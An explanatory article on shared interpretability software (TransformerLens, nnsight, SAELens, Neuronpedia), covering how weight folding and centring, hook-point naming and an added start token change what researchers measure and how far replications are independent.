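# Shared interpretability software and the independence of replications: TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight and Neuronpedia

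## What do these four libraries do, and what is a default choice?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Researchers record the numbers inside a language model while it processes text, then try to reconstruct the algorithm it uses to turn that text into a prediction. Few of them write all the code for this themselves. Much of the work on openly available models uses three Python libraries, TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens, and a website, Neuronpedia.

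This software saves its users a lot of engineering, and it comes with many small choices already made. A default is a setting that the software applies unless the user changes it. Two laboratories that use the same library will tend to share its defaults, often without noticing. If both report the same finding, the agreement may come partly from the model and partly from the shared code, and separating the two requires some knowledge of what the code does.

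### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most language models are transformers, and the usual teaching example is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, lists the model's dimensions in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a worked tour of the library.

GPT-2 Small works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of 50,257. For each token, it looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, which holds a running sum of vectors for each token position. Every later part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it. The model has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice.

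The 12 attention heads in each layer make the first addition, and only they move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one (the attention pattern), and uses those weights to take a weighted average of the values. A final matrix turns this average back into 768 numbers. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, makes the second addition and processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, called "neurons", applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768.

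Both parts read a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. With *x* for the stream as it enters a layer and LN for normalization, one layer computes

*x*_mid = *x* + Σ Attention_h(LN₁(*x*)), summed over the heads *h*

*x*_next = *x*_mid + MLP(LN₂(*x*_mid))

After the last layer, the model normalises its output once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one score for each possible next token, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since a constant added to all of them cancels out. Any vector the model computes along the way is an activation.

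### What researchers do with activations

The basic operation is caching, which means running the model once and storing its activations. TransformerLens does this through hook points, named places in the computation where a user can read or replace a value. One layer of GPT-2 Small has 17 hook points, including those for the residual stream entering the layer, the queries, the keys, the values, the attention pattern, and the neuron activations before and after the nonlinear function.

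Replacing a value is an intervention. In his notebook, Nanda sets the values of one first-layer attention head to zero, and the model's loss on a sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453. The text around the code refers to head 7, while the code zeroes head 8. The mismatch matters little in a tutorial, but someone who repeated the experiment from the text would run a different experiment from someone who copied the code.

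Activation patching is a more informative intervention. Nanda's clean prompt has John and Mary going to a store and breaks off at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right continuation is "John". In the corrupted prompt John is the giver, and the right continuation becomes "Mary". The logit for John minus the logit for Mary is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Nanda then runs the corrupted prompt again, overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one position with its value from the clean run, and computes

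score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. A patch with no effect scores 0 and a complete recovery scores 1; a patch that moved the difference to 0.769 would score one half. Repeating this for every layer and position, Nanda finds that the relevant information stays at the second mention of the name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence.

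Direct logit attribution calculates how much each attention head and MLP contributes directly to the logit difference between "John" and "Mary". The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can take each component's contribution separately, apply the final normalization with its scale fixed at the value from the actual run, and multiply by the difference between the unembedding columns for the two names. The results, plus any constant terms, add up to the model's logit difference. The method measures only direct effects, so a head that affects the output only through a later head scores close to zero, although patching would show that it matters.

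The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token the model would predict at that stage. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) traces it to a 2020 forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The nnsight developers give a short example that decodes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris". They describe it as reading a middle layer, but their code reads the last one, where the lens only reproduces the model's ordinary output.

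Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation *x* from a few active units out of many. In its basic form it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc) and *x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. Each entry of *f* is a latent, and the average number of latents active on a token is the SAE's L0. The hope is that a latent corresponds to a feature, some property of the text that the model represents. SAEs are usually much wider than their input: the example in the SAELens documentation loads roughly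 16,000 latents for a stream of 2,304 numbers.

### Who built the tools

Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. In the project's introduction, he recalls finding plenty of free software for training and running models but very little for analyzing their internals. He based the library's core features on Garcon, Anthropic's own tool for such analysis. Bryce Meyer later maintained the library, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026.

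For most of its history, TransformerLens loaded each model's published weights into its own single transformer implementation instead of running the model's original code. Nanda explains in TransformerLens' *Getting Started* that an analysis written for one model therefore works on another after a change of name, but the code that implements the models is hard to read. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes a more serious drawback: any divergence from the original implementation was "a latent source of bugs". Version 3.0, which he released in April 2026, wraps the original code instead and keeps the old loader available for existing projects.

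nnsight took the wrapping approach from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, most of them at Northeastern University, built it to expose the inputs and outputs of every module in a model written in PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. The user writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of code, and nnsight carries them out at the right moments while the model runs, either locally or on NDIF, a shared service for models too large for most laboratories. In one demonstration the team sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a value of 10, and the model inverts its meaning, producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The intervention takes three lines, against six with PyTorch's own hooks.

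Because nnsight runs the model's original code, it has no reimplementation that could be wrong. But its users have to work with the names and formats in that code. Dumas points out that the list of layers sits at one path in GPT-2 and at another in Llama, and he wrote nnterp, a wrapper around nnsight, to make the names the same across models.

SAELens took over the SAE functions that TransformerLens dropped in version 2.0. The library trains new SAEs and loads ones published by others. It is most closely integrated with TransformerLens, but its SAEs accept activations from any source. The library's introduction, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, names Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers, and another edition, *SAE Lens*, adds Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong.

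Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was a video game, and its players submitted over 10,000 explanations of neurons. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to serve researchers, as he recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). By March 2025 the site held more than 60 million latents and other units from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. A typical page shows one latent, the texts that activate it most, and a short label written by a language model. Since June 2025 the site has also hosted circuit graphs, which are diagrams showing how latents influence other latents on the way to a particular prediction.

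Some of these projects share people and fundraising. Bloom is cited with Nanda for TransformerLens, co-wrote SAELens and, by Lin's account, directed Neuronpedia's turn towards researchers. Decode, a nonprofit project, raises money for both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Lin, Tigges and Bloom also co-wrote *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for comparing SAEs through an interface on Neuronpedia. Agreement between SAELens and Neuronpedia is therefore weak evidence that different people have checked the same thing. Of the four projects, nnsight has the most distinct origin.

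### How the tools stack

The usual arrangement has four levels. The lowest is Transformers, a Hugging Face library that supplies code and published weights for most open models. TransformerLens or nnsight sits on top of it and gives access to the activations. SAELens turns those activations into latents, and Neuronpedia displays the latents with labels.

Real projects depart from this order. A researcher can feed SAELens directly from Hugging Face code, and Neuronpedia's production work now runs on interp-engine. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) says that the engine uses vLLM, a fast system for serving models, by default. Lin checks the engine's outputs against Hugging Face Transformers and other interpretability engines.

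A change in a low-level library can affect much of the software built on it. From version 4.54 of Transformers, layers in Llama and Qwen models returned a plain array of numbers instead of a tuple, a container whose first item was that array. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item had been getting the activations for all the texts in a batch, and now got them for the first text only. The bugs were silent because both are arrays of numbers, and a program can often keep running with either. The old TransformerLens loader ran its own copies of the layers, so it should have avoided this fault, though those copies could contain their own mistakes.

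### One experiment and the settings nobody typed

Suppose a student wants to know which latents are active when GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary. Using the older TransformerLens loader, she writes four lines:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release="gpt2-small-res-jb", sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid ...")
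latents = sae.encode(cache["blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"])
```

She then looks up the most active latents on Neuronpedia and reads their labels. She has typed a model, a prompt, an SAE and a location, though she did not really choose the location because it came with the SAE. Other people specified the rest of the experiment.

| Setting | What she gets | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Library versions | Whichever ones her installer fetched | The maintainers |
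| Numerical precision | 32-bit numbers | TransformerLens |
| Weight processing | Weights that the loader has folded and centred | TransformerLens |
| Start token | A special token in front of her prompt | TransformerLens |
| Place of reading | The residual stream as it enters layer 8 | Whoever trained the SAE |
| Width of the SAE and penalty on activity | Fixed before publication | Whoever trained the SAE |
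| Training text, and any rescaling of activations | Fixed before publication | Whoever trained the SAE |
| Example texts for each latent | A selection from one body of text | Whoever prepared the Neuronpedia page |
| Label | A phrase from one language model, given one set of instructions | Whoever prepared the Neuronpedia page |

Some of these affect her result a little and others a lot. Nanda ran a similar sentence, about Claire and Mary, with and without the start token, and the logit difference was 6.754 in one case and 2.782 in the other. The labels depend on the language model that wrote them. Neuronpedia's developers used GPT-3.5-Turbo at launch and conceded in their launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, that the explanations were "not currently amazing".

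### Conventions, tuned settings, bugs and artefacts

The entries in the table can cause different kinds of problems. A convention is a choice among several correct options. For example, GPT-2 works with or without a start token, and Nanda writes that he has gone back and forth on which should be the default. Both of his logit differences accurately measure the same model on slightly different inputs, and a problem arises only when a paper reports the number without the setting. For another model, one of the two settings may be wrong. Meta trained its OPT models with a start token throughout, so a measurement without one shows how the model behaves on input it never learned to handle.

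Tuned settings affect quality. No single value of λ is correct, but a very low one gives dense latents that are hard to interpret, and a very high one gives a poor reconstruction. Good values vary with the model, the layer and the type of SAE, so a default that worked well on GPT-2 may work badly on a newer model even though the software behaves as documented.

A bug makes a program's output wrong by the program's own standard. Finding one requires a reference, which is usually the Hugging Face implementation when a library has its own version of a language model. A parity test checks that the two versions give the same outputs. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.1 set the correct "rotary base" for the Llama 3.1 models. This constant controls how attention heads represent the distance between tokens. With the wrong constant, a user of the library gets activations that are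 labeled Llama 3.1 but differ from those of the model Meta published.

A pretrained artefact, such as the SAE in the student's third line, is a file of learned numbers. Those numbers reflect its trainer's conventions and tuned settings, along with any bugs in the software at the time, and the student cannot change these without training a new one. An artefact can also be incompatible with the settings it is used with. The name `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` still works with the new loader in TransformerLens 3, but that loader leaves the weights unprocessed, as the TransformerLens migration guide explains. If the SAE was trained on activations from processed weights, the student would be giving it vectors unlike those it was trained on, and she would see no error message because the vectors have the right length.

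## How does TransformerLens alter a model's weights on loading, and which measurements change?

When a user loads GPT-2 Small with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, TransformerLens downloads the weights that OpenAI published and then changes almost every matrix in the model. The function's reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists four processing options that are on by default: `fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights`, `center_unembed` and `fold_value_biases`. A fifth option, which refactors the attention matrices, is experimental and off by default. A user who wants the published weights can call `from_pretrained_no_processing` instead.

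A transformer has more parameters than it needs, so many different sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions. This lets the loader replace the published weights with a set that is easier to analyse. The predictions are mathematically guaranteed to stay the same, but other measurements, such as the length of an activation or the contribution of one attention head, may change.

### Folding layer normalization into the next layer

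In symbols, layer normalization turns a residual stream vector *x*₀ into *x*₄ in four steps:

*x*₁ = *x*₀ − mean(*x*₀)

*x*₂ = *x*₁ / √mean(*x*₁²)

*x*₃ = *x*₂ ⊙ *w*

*x*₄ = *x*₃ + *b*

Here *w* and *b* are the learned scale and shift, with 768 numbers each in GPT-2 Small, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (Real implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.) A linear map with weights *W* and bias *B* always comes next. TransformerLens treats activations as rows, so the matrix stands on the right:

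*x*₄*W* + *B* = (*x*₂ diag(*w*) + *b*)*W* + *B* = *x*₂(diag(*w*)*W*) + (*B* + *bW*)

where diag(*w*) is the matrix with *w* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The scale and shift therefore never act separately from the matrix that follows them. The loader stores

*W*_eff = diag(*w*)*W* and *B*_eff = *B* + *bW*

and discards *w* and *b*. What remains of the normalization step only subtracts the mean and rescales. The loader treats the query, key and value matrices this way, along with the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding. The order of operations matters, since *bW* needs the original *W*. In the version 2 source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* reproduces, the biases accordingly come first.

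The same option also subtracts each column's mean from every entry in that column of *W*_eff, so that each column has a mean of zero. This does not change the result, because the entries of *x*₂ sum to zero.

After these changes, the queries, the keys and the inputs to the MLP's neurons have the same values as before. The vector that passes from the normalization step to the layer changes from *x*₄ to *x*₂, so a classifier trained on *x*₄ would not work on *x*₂.

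### Centring what the layers write

Attention heads, MLPs and the unembedding all subtract the mean before they read the residual stream, so adding the same number to all 768 entries does not affect any later computation. The loader removes this shared component by centring the token and position embeddings, the output matrices of the attention heads and MLPs, and the corresponding biases. The entries of every vector written to the stream then sum to zero.

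Two vectors with three entries show what this does to geometry:

| | Raw weights | Centred weights |
|---|---|---|
| First vector | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Second vector | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Norm (length) of each | 3.74 | 1.41 |
| Cosine between them | 0.79 | −0.50 |
| First vector after subtracting the mean and rescaling | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | (1.22, −1.22, 0) |
| Second vector after subtracting the mean and rescaling | (0, 1.22, −1.22) | (0, 1.22, −1.22) |

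The model computes the same thing in both columns, but a researcher would call the vectors similar in one column and opposed in the other. Both vectors have a mean of 2, which contributes 12 of each vector's 14 units of squared length and 12 to their dot product of 11. The remaining −1 comes from the part of the vectors that affects the model's computation. The effect in real models may be much smaller. In GPT-2 Small, it depends on how large the mean is compared with the other 767 directions, which has to be measured.

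A good argument for centring is that the discarded direction does not affect the model's behaviour. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, could pick up information from the mean of a raw stream that the model cannot use. Steering experiments, in which a researcher adds a vector to the stream to change the model's output, are also affected. If the researcher set the vector's length to half the norm of the stream, it would be 1.87 in the left column and 0.71 in the right, and the model would respond differently.

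### Centring the unembedding

The unembedding has one column *u*_t for each token *t*, and after folding it also has a bias *c*_t. The loader subtracts the average column *ū* from each column and the average bias *c̄* from each bias. This lowers every logit at a given position by the same amount, *s* = *x*₂·*ū* + *c̄*. The shift cancels in the softmax and in subtraction, so probabilities don't change, and neither do logit differences, such as the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". But *s* depends on *x*₂, so it varies with the position and the prompt, and a graph of the logit for "John" across the words of a sentence can change shape.

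GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. Processing has to treat the two differently, so TransformerLens's version 3 code copies the matrix first. A researcher who compared GPT-2's input and output vectors for each word after processing would find differences that are not in OpenAI's model.

### Moving the value biases

Each attention head adds a constant *b*_V to its values. At position *i* the head averages the values with attention weights *A*_ij and multiplies by its output matrix *W*_O:

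Σ_j *A*_ij(*v*_j + *b*_V)*W*_O = (Σ_j *A*_ij *v*_j)*W*_O + *b*_V*W*_O

The last term comes out whole because the attention weights sum to one. It is the same wherever the head attends, and it makes no difference which head in the layer supplies it. The loader sets every *b*_V to zero and adds the constants to the layer's shared output bias:

*b*_O,new = *b*_O + Σ_h *b*_V^h *W*_O^h

A head's output now contains only what it computed from the text, which is usually what a researcher wants to see. The change doesn't affect the model's predictions when it runs without intervention, but it does affect some interventions. Nanda's ablation sets one head's values to zero. This removes the head's constant in a raw model, but in a processed model the constant remains in *b*_O, so the loss after ablation may differ between the two.

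Deleting individual attention weights without rescaling the others has a similar effect. The remaining weights no longer sum to one, so a raw model loses part of the constant, while a processed model keeps all of it. Activation patching and replacing a head's values with their average over many prompts both avoid the problem, because the replacement values contain the same constant as the originals.

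### Models that get less processing

These identities depend on assumptions that hold for GPT-2 but not for many newer models. Llama and several other families use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and does not subtract the mean. With RMSNorm, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), while the centred version (1, −1, 0) becomes (1.22, −1.22, 0). Centring would therefore change the model, so the loader folds only the scale *w* and does not centre the reading or writing weights.

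The loader switches off centring of the unembedding for models that soft-cap their logits, such as Gemma 2, because centring subtracts the same amount from every logit and doing this before the cap changes the odds between tokens. The cap is a function of the form *C* tanh(ℓ/*C*), which keeps the logits below *C*. Suppose *C* is 30 and two tokens have logits of 30 and 20. The cap turns these into 22.85 and 17.48, which makes the odds between the tokens about 210 to 1. If 20 were first subtracted from both, the cap would turn 10 and 0 into 9.65 and 0, and the odds would be about 15,000 to 1.

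OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output instead of its input. Each layer receives the residual stream with its mean intact, so the loader neither folds the normalisation nor centres the weights that write to the stream. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows this check in the version 3 source. The loader also leaves the normalisation unfolded in mixture-of-experts models, where a small network sends each token to a few of many MLPs.

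The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. At 16-bit precision, the rounding is coarse enough that the loader warns against processing the weights at all. Mixture-of-experts models are the most vulnerable, since a tiny error can send a token to a different expert. When the developers tested Mixtral at half precision, the errors in its logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 (TransformerLens' *Special Cases*). They recommend skipping the processing or using higher precision.

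When the loader skips a step that the user has left on, it usually logs a warning and continues loading. The same command therefore gives centred activations for GPT-2 and uncentred ones for Llama. A paper that compared the norms of the two models' residual streams would be comparing different quantities unless its authors had noticed.

### Which measurements survive

The table compares processed weights with raw ones. Its entries follow from the algebra, without accounting for rounding, and apply when the user has left all four options on.

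| Measurement | GPT-2 (layer normalization) | Llama (RMSNorm) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, loss, ranking of tokens | Same | Same |
| Logit difference between two tokens at one position | Same | Same |
| Attention patterns, queries and keys | Same | Same |
| Activations of MLP neurons | Same | Same |
| Patching scores based on logit differences | Same | Same |
| Logit of a single token | Shifted | Shifted |
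| Contribution of a component to a single token's logit | Changed | Changed |
| Norms and cosines in the residual stream | Changed | Same |
| Input to an SAE on the residual stream | Changed | Same |
| Values and outputs of individual heads | Missing a constant | Same, if the model has no value biases |
| Vector leaving the normalization step | Missing scale and shift | Missing scale |

If two groups both use the old loader, weight processing cannot explain why they agree about an attention pattern in GPT-2, but it could explain why they agree about the angle between two residual stream vectors. A third group that used nnsight on the original weights might get a different angle even if no one made a mistake.

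If the student gives raw activations to an SAE trained on centred ones, latents can turn on or off for reasons unrelated to the text. Each raw activation is a centred one plus some number *m* added to every entry, so the input to each latent shifts by *m* times the sum of that latent's encoder weights. In training *m* was always zero, so nothing pushed those sums towards sensible values.

### Are attributions from raw weights wrong?

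The TransformerLens developers recommend processed weights for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, writing in *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* that raw weights "produce different (wrong) attributions". Whether that is true depends on how the researcher uses the raw weights.

Suppose the two vectors from before are the outputs of two components, A and B, and add up to the final residual stream, (5, 4, 3). Subtracting the mean gives (1, 0, −1), which has a root mean square of 0.816. Suppose also that the final normalization has scale *w* = (1, 2, 3) and no shift, and that the difference between the unembedding columns for "John" and "Mary" is (1, 1, −1). The researcher wants to know how much A and B each contribute to the logit difference. All the recipes below divide by 0.816.

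| Recipe | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs times raw unembedding | 2.45 | 4.90 | 7.35 |
| Raw outputs, subtracting each mean but ignoring *w* | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Raw outputs, subtracting each mean and multiplying by *w* | −1.22 | 6.12 | 4.90 |
| Processed weights | −1.22 | 6.12 | 4.90 |

The model's actual logit difference is 4.90. Multiplying raw outputs by the raw unembedding gives a total of 7.35 and makes A appear to favour "John" when it favours "Mary". The developers are right to warn about this error. But a researcher who applies the final normalization by hand gets the same answer from raw weights as from processed ones. The error comes from omitting part of the model's computation, and folding makes that part harder to omit.

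The division by 0.816 is still necessary after folding, and the TransformerLens reference page includes a separate warning about this scaling. All components at one position share the same divisor, so forgetting it doesn't change their order, but it makes comparisons between positions or prompts wrong.

Measurements of individual heads still differ slightly between raw and processed weights, even when the researcher does everything correctly. In the raw weights, the constant from a head's value bias counts as part of that head's output. Processing moves the constant to the layer, which leaves the layer's total output unchanged.

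A component's contribution to a single token's logit depends on whether the unembedding is centred, which is a matter of convention. Suppose a component adds 5 to every logit. Its contribution to "John" is 5 with the raw unembedding and 0 with the centred one. The raw figure is the change in the logit of "John", while the centred figure is that change relative to the average change across all tokens. Both are correct, but the centred figure is usually more useful because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

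The recommendation is too broad for the logit lens. If the lens uses the model's own final normalization, including *w* and *b*, raw weights give exactly the right probabilities, while folding can cause the scale to be applied twice. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a library that adds a learned correction at each layer of the logit lens, loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False` because the lens applies the final normalization itself.

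Logits differ from Hugging Face's because TransformerLens centres the unembedding. The developers attribute the difference to folding, but folding changes the logits only by rounding error.

### Version 3.0 turns the processing off

Larson reversed the default in version 3.0, on 17 April 2026. The new loader, `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, leaves the weights raw, and a user who wants the old treatment makes a second call:

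```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The second line applies the same four steps as before, and the user can switch each one off separately. Setting `no_processing=True` keeps the old hook names and leaves the weights unprocessed.

Larson's reasons concern the work of maintaining a separate implementation. He writes that adding new models was the biggest difficulty in versions 1 and 2, because someone had to fit each architecture into the library's own transformer. Support lagged behind the field. The library covered roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0, compared with 48 architectures and some 9,000 models in version 3.0. He offers no argument against folding or centring. Keeping the weights raw follows from the decision to run the Hugging Face model itself, and it lets users compare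 activations directly with that model or with nnsight.

Existing scripts that still call `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` get processed weights in version 3, as they did before. But Larson intends to remove that function in the next major version, so anyone who wants to use later releases will eventually have to port their scripts.

A script that uses the new loading line without the compatibility call gets raw weights. Whether it runs without errors depends on the old hook names, and the developers have published conflicting statements about these. According to the TransformerLens compatibility page, the names are available only after the compatibility call, but the migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` working without it. The source code supports the guide, since the function that lists the hooks adds the old names without checking the mode. A ported script can therefore run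 to the end, with no crash to alert its owner, and produce the same loss and attention patterns as before but different norms and cosines for GPT-2. If it computes direct logit attribution by multiplying cached outputs by the unembedding, its result changes without warning from the bottom row of the attribution table to the top row.

The compatibility call rewrites the weights in place, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. Someone who stores activations in a notebook before and after the call will have two incompatible sets under the same names.

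These changes make a replication harder to interpret when the original study used the old loader and the replication uses the new one. Suppose a laboratory repeats a 2023 study of GPT-2 with the new loader, omits the compatibility call, and finds the same circuit but different similarities between residual stream vectors. It might report a partial failure to replicate, even though nothing was wrong with the model or the original measurements. The laboratory could first rerun its analysis with `enable_compatibility_mode()` to see whether the discrepancy disappears.

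## How do hook points and the added start token decide what is measured?

The table lists the 17 hook points in one layer of GPT-2 Small in the order the model computes them, with the names used by the older TransformerLens loader. Their full names begin with `blocks.` and the layer number.

| Hook point | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | Residual stream entering the layer | 768 per token |
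| `ln1.hook_scale`, `ln1.hook_normalized` | The divisor used in normalization, and the normalised stream | 1 and 768 per token |
| `attn.hook_q`, `attn.hook_k`, `attn.hook_v` | Queries, keys and values | 12 × 64 per token, each |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | Comparisons of queries with keys | 12 per pair of tokens |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | The same comparisons as weights that sum to one | 12 per pair of tokens |
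| `attn.hook_z` | Each head's weighted average of values | 12 × 64 per token |
| `hook_attn_out` | What all the heads together add to the stream | 768 per token |
| `hook_resid_mid` | Residual stream between attention and the MLP | 768 per token |
| `ln2.hook_scale`, `ln2.hook_normalized` | The second normalization | 1 and 768 per token |
| `mlp.hook_pre`, `mlp.hook_post` | Neurons before and after the nonlinear function | 3,072 per token, each |
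| `hook_mlp_out` | What the MLP adds to the stream | 768 per token |
| `hook_resid_post` | Residual stream leaving the layer | 768 per token |

The stream leaving layer 8 is the stream entering layer 9, so `hook_resid_post` at layer 8 and `hook_resid_pre` at layer 9 refer to the same vectors. "The layer 8 residual stream" could therefore mean the stream entering layer 8 or the one leaving it. If the original read `hook_resid_pre` and a replication reads `hook_resid_post` at the same layer, the replication measures the stream one layer too late.

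The per-head entry, `hook_z`, holds 64 numbers for each head, taken before the output matrix is applied. To get what one head adds to the residual stream, the user multiplies that head's numbers by its part of the matrix, or turns on an optional hook point that stores the product for every head.

### Why circuits are usually made of heads and MLPs

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. Switching off one attention head takes a line of code, because `hook_z` has a separate slot for each head, and a single neuron in `mlp.hook_post` is just as easy to switch off. A direction in the residual stream to which several heads contribute has no slot of its own, so the researcher has to find it and write the code that removes it.

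Connections also take more work. Every later component reads the same stream, so cutting only the connection from head A to head B means giving B a private copy of its input:

*x*_B′ = *x*_B − *a* + *ã*

where *a* is A's output and *ã* is its replacement. TransformerLens has optional hook points for such copies (`hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`). There are many connections to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but 32,491 connections if each head's query, key and value count as separate readers, along with the embeddings as a source and the final output as a reader.

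Researchers were already using attention heads as units of analysis before TransformerLens existed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies. Six of them work with attention heads, and the oldest of those six dates from 2020, two years before TransformerLens. Heads and MLPs are divisions in the architecture itself, so the software's convenience can explain only part of their popularity.

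### What nnsight exposes

nnsight has no fixed list of hook points. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues expose every module's inputs, outputs and gradients, so what is easy to reach depends on how the Hugging Face developers divided their code into modules. In GPT-2, one module computes the queries, keys and values together and returns 2,304 numbers per token, which the user has to cut into three parts and then into heads. Llama has three separate modules for this. In both models, the stream between attention and the MLP is available as the input to the second normalization.

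Attention patterns are harder to get because they are usually stored in a variable inside a function. nnterp can access them only if the model runs the slower "eager" version of attention, and a Hugging Face release that renames the variable may still break this. Dumas's standard names cover the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and MLPs, and he lists queries, keys, values and the MLP's intermediate activations as future work. Someone who learns the field through nnterp might well describe models in terms of whole layers, while a TransformerLens user would talk about heads.

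### One name, different quantities

In GPT-2 and Llama, each layer normalises the residual stream before attention. BERT, an older model from Google, normalises the sum after each addition, and OLMo 2 normalises the output of each part before adding it to the stream. A hook name that refers to a place "before the normalization" therefore has no obvious counterpart in BERT or OLMo 2.

In the new loader's compatibility mode, the same hook name can give different quantities in different models. For most models, `hook_attn_in`, `hook_mlp_in` and the separate copies for queries, keys and values give the residual stream before normalization. For OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, according to TransformerLens, these names give the stream after attention. A script that stores `hook_attn_in` for several models would therefore collect the stream before normalization for GPT-2 and the stream after attention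 for OLMo 2. Both arrays would have the expected shape, so checking shapes would not reveal the difference.

DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress the keys and values of all heads into one short vector. This vector does not split cleanly into separate key and value inputs, so the library does not offer the private copies for these models. This is the safer kind of exception because a script cannot silently read the wrong value from a hook name that does not exist.

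### Why TransformerLens adds a start token

TransformerLens puts a start token in front of any text the user enters, even for many models whose developers trained them without one. The reason given in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* is that attention heads "tend to use position 0 as a resting state". A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to move must still attend to something. Many heads put most of their weight on the first position, which researchers call an attention sink.

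Training affects how much a model's attention sink depends on the start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models pretrained with and without that token. When the start token had always come first in training, removing it at inference removed the sink and greatly reduced performance. Models pretrained without a start token formed a slightly weaker sink at whatever token came first.

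The position matters separately from the token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the sixteenth token of each text. In Llama-2-7b, the sink score of the first position fell only from 0.9321 to 0.9178 with an ordinary token there, and the start token also attracted attention in its new position. This seems to conflict with the finding that a sink can disappear along with the start token, but moving the token is a different test from removing it. Llama 2's training texts may also have contained start tokens in the middle, which happens when developers pack several documents together.

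The case for adding a start token by default is weaker for models trained without one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds attention sinks in such models, so they don't need the added token to have one, and adding it gives them an input unlike their training data. TransformerLens has since turned the default off for some models. Version 2.9.0, which TransformerLens describes as bringing several models closer to their behaviour in Hugging Face's library, did this for Bloom, and version 2.11.0 did it for Qwen. A script that relied on the default for Bloom therefore gave the model different inputs under versions 2.8.1 and 2.9.0.

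### What the start token shifts

The first position is also unusual in the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer at most positions through much of the model, but at a start token it rises sharply in the early layers. The start token's norm can therefore dominate an average. If its vector has a norm of 3,000 and each of ten ordinary tokens has a norm of 100, the average over all eleven positions is 364. Without the start token, the first ordinary token could become the outlier. If its norm also rose to 3,000, the average over the ten tokens would be 390.

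Turning the default off may therefore just move the outlier to a word the researcher cares about. Excluding the first position returns the average to 100 in both cases, but discards a word only when there is no start token.

Adding a start token shifts every position number by one. In "When John and Mary went to the store", "Mary" is at position 3, counting from zero, but moves to position 4 when the token is added. A script that patches position 3 then changes "and" instead. According to the TransformerLens documentation, off-by-one errors usually come from the setting that adds this token, and users should switch it off when they tokenize a fragment of a longer prompt.

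The start token also affects patching. Positions in GPT-2 cannot attend to later ones, so a start token has the same activations in the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching it has no effect and gives a score of zero. If the prompts instead begin with different names, the first position holds a name and may also serve as the attention sink. Patching it then changes both, and the researcher cannot tell from the score which of the two mattered.

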